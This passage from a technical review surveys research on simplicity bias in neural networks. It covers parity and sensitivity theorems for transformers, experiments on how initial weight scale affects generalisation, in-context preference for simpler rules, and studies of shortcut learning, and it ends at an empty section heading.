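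Parity is hard to learn because there are exponentially many subsets of bits it could depend on, and any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. The gradient at the start of training is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, and tiny errors hide the difference. Intermediate steps solve this problem too. Kim and Suzuki proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the whole function in a single gradient update when it is given the correct parity of one pair at a time, though those intermediate labels also reveal which bits matter.

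This account can't replace Hahn and Rofin's. PARITY on all the bits involves no unknown subset, so the proof doesn't apply. A result about all smooth models also doesn't explain why transformers have more trouble with full PARITY than LSTMs do. The account is more relevant to sparse parities, where the network has to find which bits matter. Paren suggests that attention finds these bits quickly when the gradient gives a clear enough signal, and that the signal weakens as the training data become more varied, but has not yet tested this by measuring the gradients.

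The shape of the error around a solution can also be a poor guide to how hard that solution is to reach. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines tree tensor networks, which combine inputs in pairs through small tables of adjustable numbers. For full PARITY, these networks provably lack a certain kind of false minimum where training could get stuck. But they can reach a half-learned state, with ½ in every table, from which further progress may be very difficult. Hahn and Rofin also caution that their theorem concerns the solutions, not the path training takes.

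### Inputs on which no single flip matters

Kövér and colleagues asked how much of weight space each function occupies. They counted a network as computing a function only if its output is above zero by at least a fixed margin when the answer is 1, and below zero by at least that margin when the answer is 0. This excludes networks like the hand-built one whose outputs get closer to zero as strings get longer.

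Their main theorem covers layer normalization with ε = 0, where amplification has no upper limit. Suppose one draws the weights at random from a bounded region. Then with probability 1, the network has at least

n^((d − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero, for all large enough n.

The proof starts from the same fragility, that only a small volume of weight settings produces very strong amplification on any given string. Outside that volume, the combined amplification on the string and its neighbours grows more slowly than n. Dilution reduces the effect of a flip by a factor of n, so the effect shrinks toward zero as strings get longer. Eventually it is too small to move the output across the required gap.

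Kövér and colleagues then summed the probabilities of failure over many strings and all lengths. The sum is finite, so by a standard result in probability theory, a randomly drawn network fails at only finitely many lengths.

PARITY and FIRST have no inputs of sensitivity zero, so the weight settings that compute either function for every input length have zero volume. Hahn and Rofin's theorem sets no limit for FIRST, so looking at the whole sensitivity profile gives a stronger result.

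MAJORITY passes this test easily. At 100 bits, about 84% of strings are far enough from a tie that flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged, and the share approaches 100% as strings get longer. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that MAJORITY occupies a positive volume.

The theorem shows a real bias in transformers, because inputs with sensitivity zero are less common in functions chosen at random. A random transformer has at least one such input with probability 1, and usually a great many. If coin tosses decide a function's outputs instead, an input has sensitivity zero when all n of its neighbours have the same output as it does, which has probability 2^(−n). There are 2^n inputs, so the expected number with sensitivity zero is exactly one, and for long strings about 63% of these functions have at least one.

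Kövér and colleagues also trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Inputs of sensitivity zero | Minimum sharpness for long inputs | Volume of weight settings | Learned at 100 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | n | none | 1 | zero | no |
| FIRST | 1 | none | none proved | zero | yes |
| MAJORITY | about 0.8√n | nearly all | none proved | positive (conjectured) | yes |

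Average sensitivity predicts these outcomes better than volume does. The scratchpad experiment also suggests this. Each step computes the parity of two bits. This function also has zero volume, because none of its inputs has sensitivity zero, but transformers learned it on strings of about 300 bits.

The theorem by Kövér and colleagues is about weights drawn at random, which is not how training finds them, so it doesn't establish their claim that functions of zero volume are unlearnable. Training can approach a solution of zero volume, just as a ball rolls towards the lowest point of a bowl even though that point has zero area. Volume is a serious obstacle only if training can't get close enough to a solution, and how close it must get depends on the length of the strings.

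### How long is long enough?

The theorems apply to sufficiently long inputs without giving a length. For a model with LLaMA 7B's width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the exponent in Kövér and colleagues' formula is about 59. Until the input length n reaches about 535, n^59 is larger than 2^n, the number of bit strings of that length. The guarantee therefore can't hold for shorter inputs, and it may begin only at much greater lengths. Even at 1,000 bits, the guaranteed inputs would make up less than one in 10^120 of all strings, so no test on random strings would find them. For a two-layer network of width 128, the corresponding minimum length is about 206.

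Hahn and Rofin's inequality is also very loose at practical lengths, because C grows exponentially with the width and with the strength of attention above the first layer. For a two-layer network of width 128 with moderate attention in the second layer, C can exceed 10^222. The inequality would then not force any amplification until strings were more than 10^440 bits long. Yet the predicted differences between PARITY and the other functions appeared in experiments at 10 to 30 bits, so the mechanism identified in the proof seems to operate at much shorter lengths than the proof can guarantee.

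The case of ε > 0 shows even more clearly how far the asymptotic results are from practice. Standard software always sets ε above zero, which caps the amplification. Kövér and colleagues proved that, on long enough strings, such a transformer can't compute any function with the required gap except the two that always give the same answer. That rules out MAJORITY, yet networks with a small positive ε learned it perfectly at 100 bits.

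It is also unclear how far the results apply to today's language models. Both sets of theorems concern encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models are decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' limit on one-layer networks holds for both designs, because in a single layer only the last position's output affects the answer, and that position can attend to the whole string in either design. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether deeper decoders face different limits.

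The dilution behind the theorems does affect transformers at ordinary lengths. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on FIRST with short strings could fail on longer ones, even though the rule only requires reading the first bit. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the string's length corrected this. It also helped translation models handle sentences longer than those they were trained on.

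## The case that the bias leads to the intended rule

The case for simplicity bias is that no learner can do well on every function, but one that favours simple functions will do well in practice if the rules behind real data are simple too. Such a network may do poorly on PARITY, but this matters little if people rarely want it to compute PARITY.

### Real data are simpler than they could be

David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem shows that every learner gets half of the unseen labels right when averaged over all possible ways of labelling inputs with 0 or 1. A bias that improves accuracy on simple functions must therefore reduce it on complex ones. But Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that the reduction can be tiny, because complex functions are so much more numerous. Fewer than one in 100 million functions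 on seven bits have a program of 100 bits or less. A learner could predict all of those perfectly and, on average, do only very slightly worse than chance on the rest.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data are nothing like the average case in Wolpert's theorem. They use a trained network as a compression program. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, a suitable code can store that label in log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, instead of a whole bit. The total compressed length is the sum of these code lengths plus the length of a description of the network. Random labels can't be compressed, so no network of limited size can predict a large set of them noticeably better than chance. If a network does compress the labels of a real dataset, those labels must have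 a short description.

Goldblum and colleagues found that networks compressed the labels of two sets of photographs and of most of the data tables they tested. They also turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Convolutional networks rely on neighbouring pixels being related, which is not true of columns in a table. The networks still predicted well, and an upper bound on their error, based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed, was close to their actual error.

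The inputs also seem to vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates of about 15 for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, and about 35 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values. All of this evidence comes from datasets that researchers chose to study, often because learning works on them, so it may overstate how simple useful rules are in general.

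### Weakening the bias on purpose

Networks favour simple functions and also do well on new inputs, but some other property could explain their success. To test whether the bias is responsible, researchers need to change its strength and leave the rest of the network alone. Mingard and colleagues did this in the published version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

The experiment used a network with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units. Its initial weights came from a bell curve whose spread, σ, ranged from 1 to 8. When σ is large, each layer magnifies small differences between inputs. After ten layers, two inputs that differ in a single bit can give unrelated outputs, so the truth table looks more random. In the limit of infinite depth and σ, all functions become equally likely.

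At σ = 1, untrained networks behaved much like the ReLU networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied, where the most common function has a probability of about 1%. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average function has a probability of only 2^−128, so each of the simplest ones would appear about once in 30 trillion draws.

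The researchers then trained networks on target functions of varying Lempel-Ziv complexity, with 1,000 runs for each target. In each run they picked 64 of the 128 inputs at random, trained the network until it labelled all 64 correctly, and measured its error on the other 64. An unbiased learner gets about half of the new inputs wrong, whatever the target.

On simple targets, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds of network did poorly. Because the design, training method and data were the same throughout, this is better evidence than a correlation across different networks.

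But it doesn't show which kind of simplicity matters. A larger σ gives functions that have longer descriptions and are also more sensitive to small changes in the input. Xu and colleagues found that training may not remove the rapid fluctuations that large initial weights produce.

### Balancing the number of complex functions

A factor of 10^25 looks like an ample preference for simplicity. It falls short because the number of functions grows even faster. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so each extra bit of complexity doubles the number. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), in line with the coding-theorem bound, the two effects cancel:

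(number of functions) × (probability of each) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−K) = 1.

A random network is then about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution of complexity at σ = 1, but at σ = 8 almost all random networks computed complex functions.

A slightly weaker bias would make complex functions collectively more likely than simple ones. If each function's probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), the combined probability of all functions of complexity K would grow as 2^(0.1K). A random network would then be about 1,000 times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20.

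We can roughly estimate how the balance affects learning by assuming that, among the functions that fit m training labels, the chance that a network learns each one is proportional to that function's probability before training.

1. A function unrelated to the target fits all m labels by luck with probability 2^(−m).
2. At each level of complexity there are 2^K functions, each with a weight of 2^(−K). Those that fit by luck therefore have a combined weight of about 2^(−m).
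3. The target has complexity T, so its own weight is 2^(−T). It outweighs the lucky functions at any one level once m is greater than T.
4. There are about 128 levels, or 2^7, so the target outweighs all the lucky functions together once m is greater than about T + 7.

So a target of complexity 20 needs about 27 labels. If the weights fell only as 2^(−K/2), it would need about 76, more than the 64 in the experiment. An unbiased learner would need nearly all 128. The calculation ignores functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs, but a learner that chose one of those would make few errors.

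Mingard and colleagues made a more careful prediction of the same type. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions and multiplied the result by the probability that an untrained network computes a function of that complexity. The prediction closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, for several targets and training set sizes.

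### A learner with a limit on complexity

Another way to test the explanation is to exclude complex functions. Mingard and colleagues trained on 100 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^28 functions that fit the training data, few enough for a computer to check every one. They discarded every function above a maximum complexity and let the unbiased learner choose at random among the rest. They also discarded any trained network that had learned a function above that limit.

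When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. The error on new inputs was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly. The error of the networks with σ = 1 hardly changed, because they rarely learned complex functions even when the limit allowed them. In 10,000 runs on one target, the networks with σ = 1 learned only functions with a complexity of about 70 or less, while those with σ = 8 learned only functions with a complexity of about 70 or more.

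A standard guarantee explains the straight line. With confidence 1 − δ, a learner that fits m examples has an error of at most

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where H is the number of functions it considers. When H is about 2^K, ln H grows in proportion to K.

This formula doesn't refer to simplicity, so the guarantee gives no reason of its own to prefer simple functions. A short list of very complicated functions would give the same guarantee, provided that one of them fits the data. In an example from the 2023 version of the paper, knowing that exactly 32 of the 128 outputs are 1 rules out all but about one in 200 million functions, yet most of the remaining ones are irregular.

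### Longer inputs and images

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-bit setting "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists study magnets with a model much simpler than any real magnet, and that the puzzle already arises in full with a small network, which could fit the 64 training labels with any of 2^64 functions. They also added an experiment with 128 input bits, in which ordinary networks did well on simple functions but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger σ did not generalise at all.

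For images, they trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Increasing σ or the number of layers raised the error on new images. Lempel-Ziv complexity is impractical here, so they measured complexity as the share of images for which a small change in the pixels can alter the network's label. By this measure, untrained networks with a larger σ computed more complex functions.

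Giving random labels to 25% or 50% of the digits made the target more complex and, as with complex Boolean functions, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased networks. These results fit the explanation, but they don't test the balance itself, because nobody can count the functions of each complexity on real images.

### When the intended rule is complex

The function that networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target when σ = 1 and more complex when σ = 8. A strongly biased network thus tends to err by leaving out part of the rule.

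By the rough calculation above, if a rule takes more bits to describe than there are training labels, the bias will usually favour some simpler function that fits the labels by luck. More labels can solve this, provided they cover the parts of the rule that make it complex. For example, if the intended rule is a simple rule with a few exceptions, and no training example involves an exception, the simple rule alone fits just as well and is more probable.

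When some labels are wrong, the data look more complex than the rule that produced them, and a network that fitted every detail would learn the errors too. The 2023 paper suggests that in such cases a bias towards functions even simpler than the true one could improve predictions on average.

A short description doesn't guarantee success either. In the 2023 paper's five-bit experiments, networks with σ = 1 trained on 16 of the 32 inputs learned to copy one input bit. They did less well on the function that returns 1 when the last two bits match. Its truth table is just 1001 repeated eight times, yet none of 100 million random networks produced it. With seven bits and 100 of the 128 inputs for training, the networks learned both functions well. On PARITY, the five-bit networks did worse than guessing, which is one example of the no-free-lunch theorem's implication that a bias that helps on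 some functions must hurt on others.

For some intended rules, a bias towards simplicity may favour a different rule. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) examines how to infer what people want from what they do. Because people don't always act in their own interest, any such inference must split behaviour into a set of preferences and a method of acting on them. Many splits predict exactly the same behaviour, including one that treats people as having no preferences and attributes everything to the method. The paper argues that splits like this have shorter descriptions than any reasonable account, so choosing the simplest would not recover what people want. More observations would not help, because all these splits predict the same behaviour.

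### Simple sequences in language models

Language models also favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences higher probability than much smaller versions did.

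This preference could come from the training text, so they also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights. Each random network generated a ten-symbol binary sequence, and they measured its complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated. Random networks produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and the trained model had an even stronger preference. The random networks' preference can't come from text, but this measure mainly detects repetition, which is only one kind of simplicity.

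A preference for simple sequences doesn't show what a model will do when a simple rule and a complex rule both fit the same examples. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

Researchers trained small transformers on sequences from two kinds of random process. In an order-1 process, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last symbol, and in an order-3 process they depend on the last three. An order-3 process in which the two older symbols have no effect is equivalent to an order-1 process, so both kinds can fit an order-1 sequence. The transformers predicted from only the last symbol when the prompt came from an order-1 process, and from the last three when it came from an order-3 process.

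The same preference appeared in a task where each input was a list of 20 numbers and the answer was a weighted sum of either all 20 or only the first ten. With between 10 and 20 examples in the prompt, either kind of rule could fit perfectly. When the answers came from a ten-number rule, the transformer's predictions were closer to the ten-number solution than to the 20-number one.

### Why a good predictor prefers the simpler rule

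Deora and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model has seen equal numbers of order-1 and order-3 processes in training. The best way to predict is to weight each kind by how probable it makes the prompt. For a prompt of T symbols from an alphabet of V symbols, the logarithm of that probability for order s is roughly

(fit to the prompt) − ½ × V^s × (V − 1) × ln T.

The subtracted term penalises complexity. An order-3 process has many more adjustable probabilities than an order-1 process, so it can produce many more kinds of sequence and gives less probability to each. With three symbols and a prompt of 300 symbols, the penalty is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3. If the process is order 1, the extra memory barely improves the fit, so order 1 scores much higher. If it is order 3, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to the prompt length T, while the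 penalty grows only with ln T, so a long enough prompt favours order 3.

Under this explanation, the preference depends on the training data. Deora and colleagues confirmed this by training transformers only on order-3 processes. Given an order-1 sequence, these models still used the last three symbols. The transformers in the main experiments had therefore learned the preference from a mixture of simple and complex tasks, rather than getting it directly from the bias in random networks. LSTMs could learn it too, but had to be much larger to do so reliably.

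The main addition to the findings of Goldblum and colleagues is that a language model's preference for simple rules may come partly from its architecture and partly from training data in which simple rules are common. Deora and colleagues describe work by Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), who link in-context learning to a form of data compression that rewards both accurate predictions and simple rules.

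Finally, Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 a choice much like the one between FIRST and MAJORITY. Each of 50 prompts contained strings of five to seven bits, with labels that matched both the first bit and the majority of three randomly chosen bits. On a new string where the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 generally followed the first bit. This shows a preference between two rules, which familiarity could explain as well as simplicity could.

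In other prompts, every label matched the majority and disagreed with the first bit. GPT-4's answers then agreed more with the majority, which Deora and colleagues take as evidence that it can use the complex rule when necessary. But "return the opposite of the first bit" also fits all of those examples and gives the same answer as the majority rule on the new string, so GPT-4 may have only switched from one very simple rule to another.

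### What the explanation covers

Mingard and colleagues limit their claim to what they call the first-order question, which is why networks with far more weights than examples generalise at all. The second-order question is how to improve a network that already generalises. They can't use their theory to tell which of two good networks is better, or why. They expect other biases, including some that come from training, to account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

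The theory also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. In the seven-bit experiments, the training set was a random sample of the inputs, so a function that was wrong on many inputs would probably be wrong on some training examples and would not fit the training data. The factor (1 − ε)^m expresses this. If the training set contains only easy inputs, a function can be wrong on every hard input and still fit the training data perfectly, however many easy examples are added.

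## The case that the bias leads to shortcuts

A preference for simple functions does harm when a simple rule fits the training examples well enough but the intended rule is more complex. A network that is supposed to recognise cows may learn to recognise grass instead, because cows in photographs usually stand on grass. Researchers in this area use "feature" to mean a property of the input that helps to predict the label. They also use "shortcut" more loosely than above, for any rule that predicts the label on all or most training examples but not reliably outside the training data.

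### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Much of the argument goes back to Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built datasets in which every example had several features, any one of which was enough to predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by how few linear pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone.

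Shah and colleagues used one dataset in which each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a linear function could separate the classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, and separating them takes a piecewise linear function with four pieces. They then rotated the data at random so that no feature lined up with a single input.

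Researchers tested which features trained networks used by shuffling some features among the test examples and leaving the rest alone. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the performance of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect on the predictions. One network with 2,000 units did not use the complex features even when there were 249 of them. The complex features were not too hard to learn, because networks trained without the simple feature learned them perfectly from the same number of examples.

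The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy given only the photographs. A small change to the digit could ruin the networks' predictions.

Networks probably learn only the simple feature because, once it accounts for every label, almost no error is left to make them learn another. A network that has already fitted slow waves fails to learn fast ones for the same reason. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one intermediate layer and inputs containing one linear feature, one three-band feature and noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of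 roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

None of these networks had made a mistake on the data they were given. A further experiment is more troubling, because the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the exceptions to the simple feature instead of learning a feature that explained them. Without the simple feature in the data, they scored 100% on new examples.

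### What later work changed

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early evidence came from semi-synthetic datasets, where it is easy to say what a feature is. They defined the bias rigorously for networks with one intermediate layer and showed that these networks have it. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reproduced the image result with a small network. The network still did not use the photographs when it was trained with Muon, a recent algorithm that gives more weight to less prominent features.

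The main correction is that a network can learn a feature without relying on it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) noted that Shah and colleagues had tested image shortcuts only where the digit in each image always matched the photograph of a car or truck beside it. They lowered the match rate to 99% and 95%, then retrained only the last layer of each network on a small set of images in which the digit was uninformative. The retrained networks classified the photographs almost as well as networks that had never seen the digits. The earlier layers had therefore learned to tell cars from trucks.

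With a perfect match, the outcome depended on how much harder the second feature was. The network had still learned the lower image when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph. In a similar test, *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained without the shortcut.

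Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. When every training image had the matching background, accuracy on the worst-affected group of mismatched images was 38%, but it was 94% when the birds were shown on a plain grey background. However, the network had first been trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds before it was trained on images with the shortcut.

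In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some layers of a network on data with a shortcut and the others on data without it. No single layer, including the last, accounted for the loss of accuracy. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later ones mostly by losing information about the intended feature.

### A feature can be simple but hard to pick up

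A network's preference for a feature depends on more than the feature's simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Suppose the colour of a dot in an image reveals the label. The rule "red means yes" is equally simple whether the dot covers four pixels or half the image, but the large dot is far more available.

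Hermann and colleagues generated examples from two hidden numbers, each of which indicated the label by its sign, so both features needed only one linear piece. They multiplied each number by its own factor and mixed the two into a list of 100 inputs. Networks tended to rely on the feature with the larger factor, even when it was less predictive. In one case, the shortcut's factor was 64 times that of the intended feature, and the shortcut was right 85% of the time, against 90% for the intended feature. The networks used the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and linear networks showed little of it.

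A calculation based on the neural tangent kernel suggests how the two properties trade off. For a wide ReLU network with one intermediate layer, the feature with the larger value of

a × μ

has more influence, where a is the feature's strength and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero before scaling. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 85% to μ = 1.04, so the less accurate feature would win once it was about 1.24 times as strong. The result gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size. It relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features shows up only in the ninth derivative of the quantity that Hermann and colleagues analyse.

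In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if that colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on images where the bird and background were mismatched.

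Simplicity still matters on its own, because the theorem of Shah and colleagues holds even when the two classes lie much closer together along the simple feature than along the complex one. In practice, though, these properties are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of availability in trained networks and finds that measured availability rises as the shortcut becomes more predictive.

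### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to put simplicity and predictivity on the same scale. Like Goldblum and colleagues, they treat a predictive rule as a way to compress a dataset's labels. The total cost in bits is

L(p) + the sum over all examples of −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the description length of the rule p, and p(y | x) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label y for input x. Marty and colleagues propose that a network learns whichever rule makes this total smallest.

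The first part is a fixed price, whereas the second grows with the number of examples. A simple but unreliable rule is therefore cheapest for small datasets, and a complex but accurate rule becomes cheaper for large ones. If c is a rule's average cost per label, the switch comes at

N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (c_simple − c_complex).

Suppose a digit's colour predicts its label 75% of the time, and its shape always does. Storing a label then takes 0.81 bits on average with the colour rule and none with the shape rule. For illustration, let the colour rule take 20 bits to describe and the shape rule 2,000. With 1,000 examples, the colour rule needs 20 + 811 = 831 bits in total, far fewer than the shape rule. With 5,000 examples, it needs 4,076 bits, while the shape rule still needs 2,000. The shape rule starts to need fewer bits at 1,980 / 0.811, or about 2,440 examples. This point comes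 later when the shortcut is more reliable. If colour were right 95% of the time, each label would take 0.29 bits and the point would come at about 6,900 examples, and if colour were always right, the colour rule would need fewer bits for any number of examples.

Marty and colleagues estimate description length from how fast a network learns. They train networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature is informative, and add up the extra bits needed to encode new labels before the network has fully learned the rule. If the first 4,000 labels each needed half an extra bit on average and later labels needed none, the description length would be 2,000 bits. A rule is simple by this measure if a given network learns it from few examples, so the measure reflects availability as well as the length of the rule.

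### Why more data can help or hurt

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a small fully connected network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digit images came from two sources, or environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red. In the other, the colours were reversed.

In the first test, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour gave the right answer 75% of the time. As in the worked example, networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more data relied on shape. Here more data removed the shortcut because the images that contradicted it became too numerous to treat as exceptions.

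The second test reversed the roles. The two environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself, and 15% of the labels were wrong, which limited the shape rule to 85% accuracy. Each image also carried a watermark in its last column of pixels, chosen from 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and combine it with the colour to predict every label, including the wrong ones. This rule is complex, and it fails on images from a new environment.

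With moderate amounts of data, networks used the digit's shape, but with more data they switched to the watermarks. Encoding each label with the shape rule takes 0.61 bits here, so if the watermark rule took 6,000 more bits to describe, it would give the shorter total encoding from about 9,800 examples. More data favours the rule that best predicts the training labels, whether or not it is the intended one. The preference for simplicity kept these networks on the intended rule while the dataset was small.

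Across many versions of the two tests, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to shape earlier when colour was made less reliable, and switched away from shape later when watermark patterns were added. These switches were gradual, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change from one feature to another.

This is strong evidence that description length and accuracy together determine which feature a network relies on, at least in small networks with neatly separated features. The theory doesn't explain why a feature has a long description, since its description lengths come from the learning curves of the same kind of network. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could shorten the descriptions of complex rules, so that a network would adopt them after fewer examples.

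### When a stronger shortcut helps

The compression account implies that a more reliable shortcut should be harder to displace. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found cases where the opposite happened. They trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The intended rule labelled each list by whether its sum was odd or even, and the shortcut labelled it by whether its largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of the 16,384 training examples on which the two rules agreed, and trained each design from 30 random starting points. A run counted as a success if, at any point in training, the network correctly labelled all 2,048 test lists on which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

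| Share of training examples on which the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs succeeded | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The one-layer networks behaved as the compression account suggests. At 90%, they learned the shortcut and kept it for all 15,000 passes through the data. The two-layer networks also learned the shortcut first, but most of them later replaced it with the intended rule.

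Chou and Hoang's explanation is that the shortcut becomes saturated. Once a network gets most examples right with high confidence, those examples hardly affect its weights, and the minority that contradict the shortcut affect them more. A second layer lets the network learn the intended rule while the first still computes the shortcut. In the two-layer networks, each contradicting example did affect the weights about 17 times as much as an agreeing one on average.

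That pull can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio was about 9 in the one-layer networks that never escaped. One would expect a ratio of roughly 9 if training had reached an equilibrium, with the 10% of contradicting examples exactly offsetting the other 90%.

The two-layer networks also failed to find the intended rule on balanced data. The shortcut can't explain this failure, because at 50% it carries no information. Learning the shortcut may have helped the other networks by teaching them a useful step, since telling whether one number is odd is part of telling whether a sum is. Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this idea. When attention to the largest number peaked, the two-layer networks trained at 90% already distinguished odd from even numbers well, while those trained at 50% did so poorly. On this reading, training may need an intermediate step to reach the rule that compresses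 the data best.

The result did not hold in every setting. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer runs succeeded at 90%, but 15 of them later fell back to the shortcut. When the numbers went up only to 10, networks with two layers and two heads succeeded in every run, even on balanced data. Chou and Hoang also tried tasks based on remainders after division by 3, where a useless shortcut is right a third of the time. Two-layer networks again did worst or nearly worst when the shortcut was useless. But on one of these tasks a one-layer network had the highest success rate, at 50%, so the advantage of depth is less general than the effect of imbalance.

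### Is the data to blame?

Defenders of simplicity bias can answer that a shortcut is as much a fault of the data as of the learner. If every image of a 0 also shows a car and every image of a 1 also shows a truck, nothing in the examples indicates that the vehicles matter. A network that classifies by the digits has learned a correct rule for its training data, and a preference for complex rules would be no more likely to produce the intended one.

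This answer holds whenever the shortcut is right on every training example. The denominator in the formula for the switch point is then zero or negative, and more data of the same kind can't help. This may be true of training sets with only easy problems, since some shortcuts fail only on longer inputs. The answer is also persuasive when the shortcut adds information that the intended feature lacks. The most accurate predictor for the training data would then use both, and any learner optimized for accuracy will tend to use both too.

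A model can rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature predicts every training label and the shortcut does not, as in the noisy experiment by Shah and colleagues. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, analysed such a case in a linear model with 300 inputs. One input always matched the label. A second, the shortcut, was ten times as large but matched it only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On new data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than guessing.

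This happens because of how the usual training method chooses among models that make no errors. It tends towards the one that achieves a given margin (the distance by which every example is on the correct side of the boundary) with the smallest weights. A weight of 0.1 on the large input has as much effect as a weight of 1 on the reliable one. The model can then use small weights on the noise to memorise the examples where the large input indicates the wrong answer. Puli and colleagues proved that this can happen even when there are more examples than weights. Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks, but their inputs contained no noise that a network could use to memorise exceptions.

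Removing the shortcut from the data does not always prevent harm either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can harm performance on some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the network than others. In the linear example, changing the learner was enough to prevent reliance on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues proved that a model with the same margin on every example would use only the reliable input. Training objectives that encouraged equal margins also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, with no change to the training data.

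## Does the bias at initialization survive training?

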